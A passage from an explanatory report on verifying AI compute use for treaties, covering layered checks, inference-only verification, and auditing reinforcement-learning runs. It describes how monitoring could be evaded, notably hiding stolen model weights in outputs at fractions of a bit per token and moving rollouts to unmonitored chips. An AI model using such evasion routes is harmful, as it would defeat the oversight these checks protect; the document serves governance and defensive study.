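Baker and colleagues fit these methods into a wider plan, based on the literature and 18 expert interviews. A verifier has to establish four things: that declared work is real, that it follows the rules, that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat needs to defeat only the weakest check, so they propose six largely independent layers, each of which would cover all four if fully developed.

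| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Flaws may be impossible to repair |
| Network taps | Devices sample the traffic between machines and compare it with the declared work | Nobody has solved how to analyse the traffic |
| Outside sensors | Verifiers repeat samples of work and use readings such as power to check that the total adds up | Imprecise, and needs trusted clusters |
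| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can report breaches safely | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another's projects | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues list workload classification, which includes the power and chip-reading methods described earlier, only as one of 15 supporting measures. They consider it too coarse to complete any of the four tasks, because a rule may allow one kind of training and forbid another. Inspectors can still use it to decide where to look.

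The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Meta listed 222 core contributors to its Llama 3 models and Google listed 712 to Gemini, which means that many people could notice a false log. That protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the work. The technical layers will probably remain possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress.

### Checking inference only

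A simpler system, called inference-only verification, would allow monitored chips only to run approved models. The verifier would have to recompute individual answers, each of which depends on a fixed model and a known input, but would not have to follow a model through thousands of updates.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes this procedure for a different purpose, catching thieves who hide stolen weights in a model's answers. The server logs every input and output, the versions of the model and code, and the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in picking each token. A separate server re-runs a random sample of the logged inputs on a trusted copy of the model, and staff investigate large differences between the new and logged outputs. The sample must be unpredictable, or someone could cheat only on answers that nobody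 will check.

Rounding causes occasional mismatches here too, and a verifier that checks millions of answers will eventually see an unlucky series of mismatches. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a method that keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, however long the checking continues. In tests on four models, the method quickly caught every attacker that did not know the seed. Some attackers that knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, a trillion tokens could carry about 4 gigabytes, which is far less than a large model but enough for many smaller secrets.

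### Applying the checks to reinforcement learning

A rollout from an approved model passes this check, even if someone trains on the text later. To rule out RL, the verifier must also confirm that the weights on the servers do not change and determine where the outputs go.

The check gives some evidence about which weights were in use. Prime Intellect's servers received a new version about every 25 minutes, and if only the starting version were approved, rollouts from later versions should eventually fail the check. But a single step changes few of the weights, so the next version may produce almost the same text. No one appears to have published a measurement of how many RL steps a model can take before it fails a check with a tolerance. A more direct method would be to copy the weights from chip memory at random moments, which Shavit suggests for both inference and training.

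Keeping the weights fixed would slow RL considerably, even if some training continued elsewhere. Developers refresh the weights every few minutes because a model learns best from its own recent attempts. With only one approved version of the weights, a developer could collect one very large batch of rollouts and train on the best of them, but could not repeat this thousands of times.

Controlling where the outputs go is harder because text takes up little space. The 12 trillion tokens of rollouts in the EU example would come to about 48 terabytes, or less than 10 megabytes a second over 58 days. A limit on outgoing data high enough for a busy chatbot would also let the rollouts through. The verifier would need to know who received the text, but when a company's own agents produce it, the company is the legitimate recipient.

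The learning could then take place on chips outside the system. In the earlier example, learning needed only 16% of the chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on inference-only checks, concludes that the existing prototypes would probably not slow RL much for this reason. According to the essay, any one of three stronger measures would probably work against current training methods:

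- accounting for more than 95% of the monitored chips' computation or memory
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes and reloading only approved weights
- repeating outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data

The essay's author knew of no prototype that reached these levels, but later judged that developers could build such measures at short notice.

If the rules allow some RL, the verifier has to check the run itself. The log would need to record which version of the weights generated each part of a rollout, the random seeds, the output of every tool call, the scores and the resulting weight update. A web search may return different results a month later, so the verifier would have to use the recorded output and separately judge whether it was genuine.

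Checking a rollout can take less chip time than writing it, because the verifier, like the learning chips, can process all the rollout's tokens together. At the utilisation assumed earlier, 10% for writing and 40% for processing finished text, checking would take about a quarter of the chip time. Processing tokens together rounds numbers differently from writing them one at a time, so a verifier that uses this faster method has to tolerate small differences in the results.

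In RL, the verifier also can't fix the order of the data in advance, which is one of the best defences against invented transcripts, because the model creates the data during the run. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to RL. A developer could still commit to the tasks, their order and the seeds, which would leave it less freedom to invent rollouts. Baker and colleagues suggest examining how the developer generates the data, but they have no tested procedure for this.

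### Which checks to build first

The AI Futures Project's plan *AI 2040* proposes starting with inference-only checks and adding verified training later. One reason for this order is that a list of approved models and sampled answers is easier to check than a training run. Starting with inference could also make a pause in training less disruptive. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) considers none of the technical tools ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. If inference checks worked, the data centres could reopen to serve customers.

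Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into this approach. Training verification would let some training continue within agreed limits, whereas inference-only checks suit a complete pause. Lui considers training verification harder, and she does not argue for going straight to it or call inference-only verification useless.

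Her distinction matters because the main American proposals of late 2026, including Amodei's plan and California's SB 27, would allow training to continue. In Larsen and Dean's example of a slowdown, about half of all compute serves customers. Inference-only checks could cover that half, but the training limits would apply to the rest.

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo lists example claims to verify, such as that chips run only inference or that training follows agreed code and data, and asks governments and companies which matter most. Companies that build the tools do not have to choose entirely between these two kinds of claim, because network taps, trusted clusters and exactly repeatable software would help verify both. Tests for invented transcripts and a way to check RL runs are specific to training. If work on them waits until inference checks are finished,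 a pause could end years before anyone can verify the training that follows.
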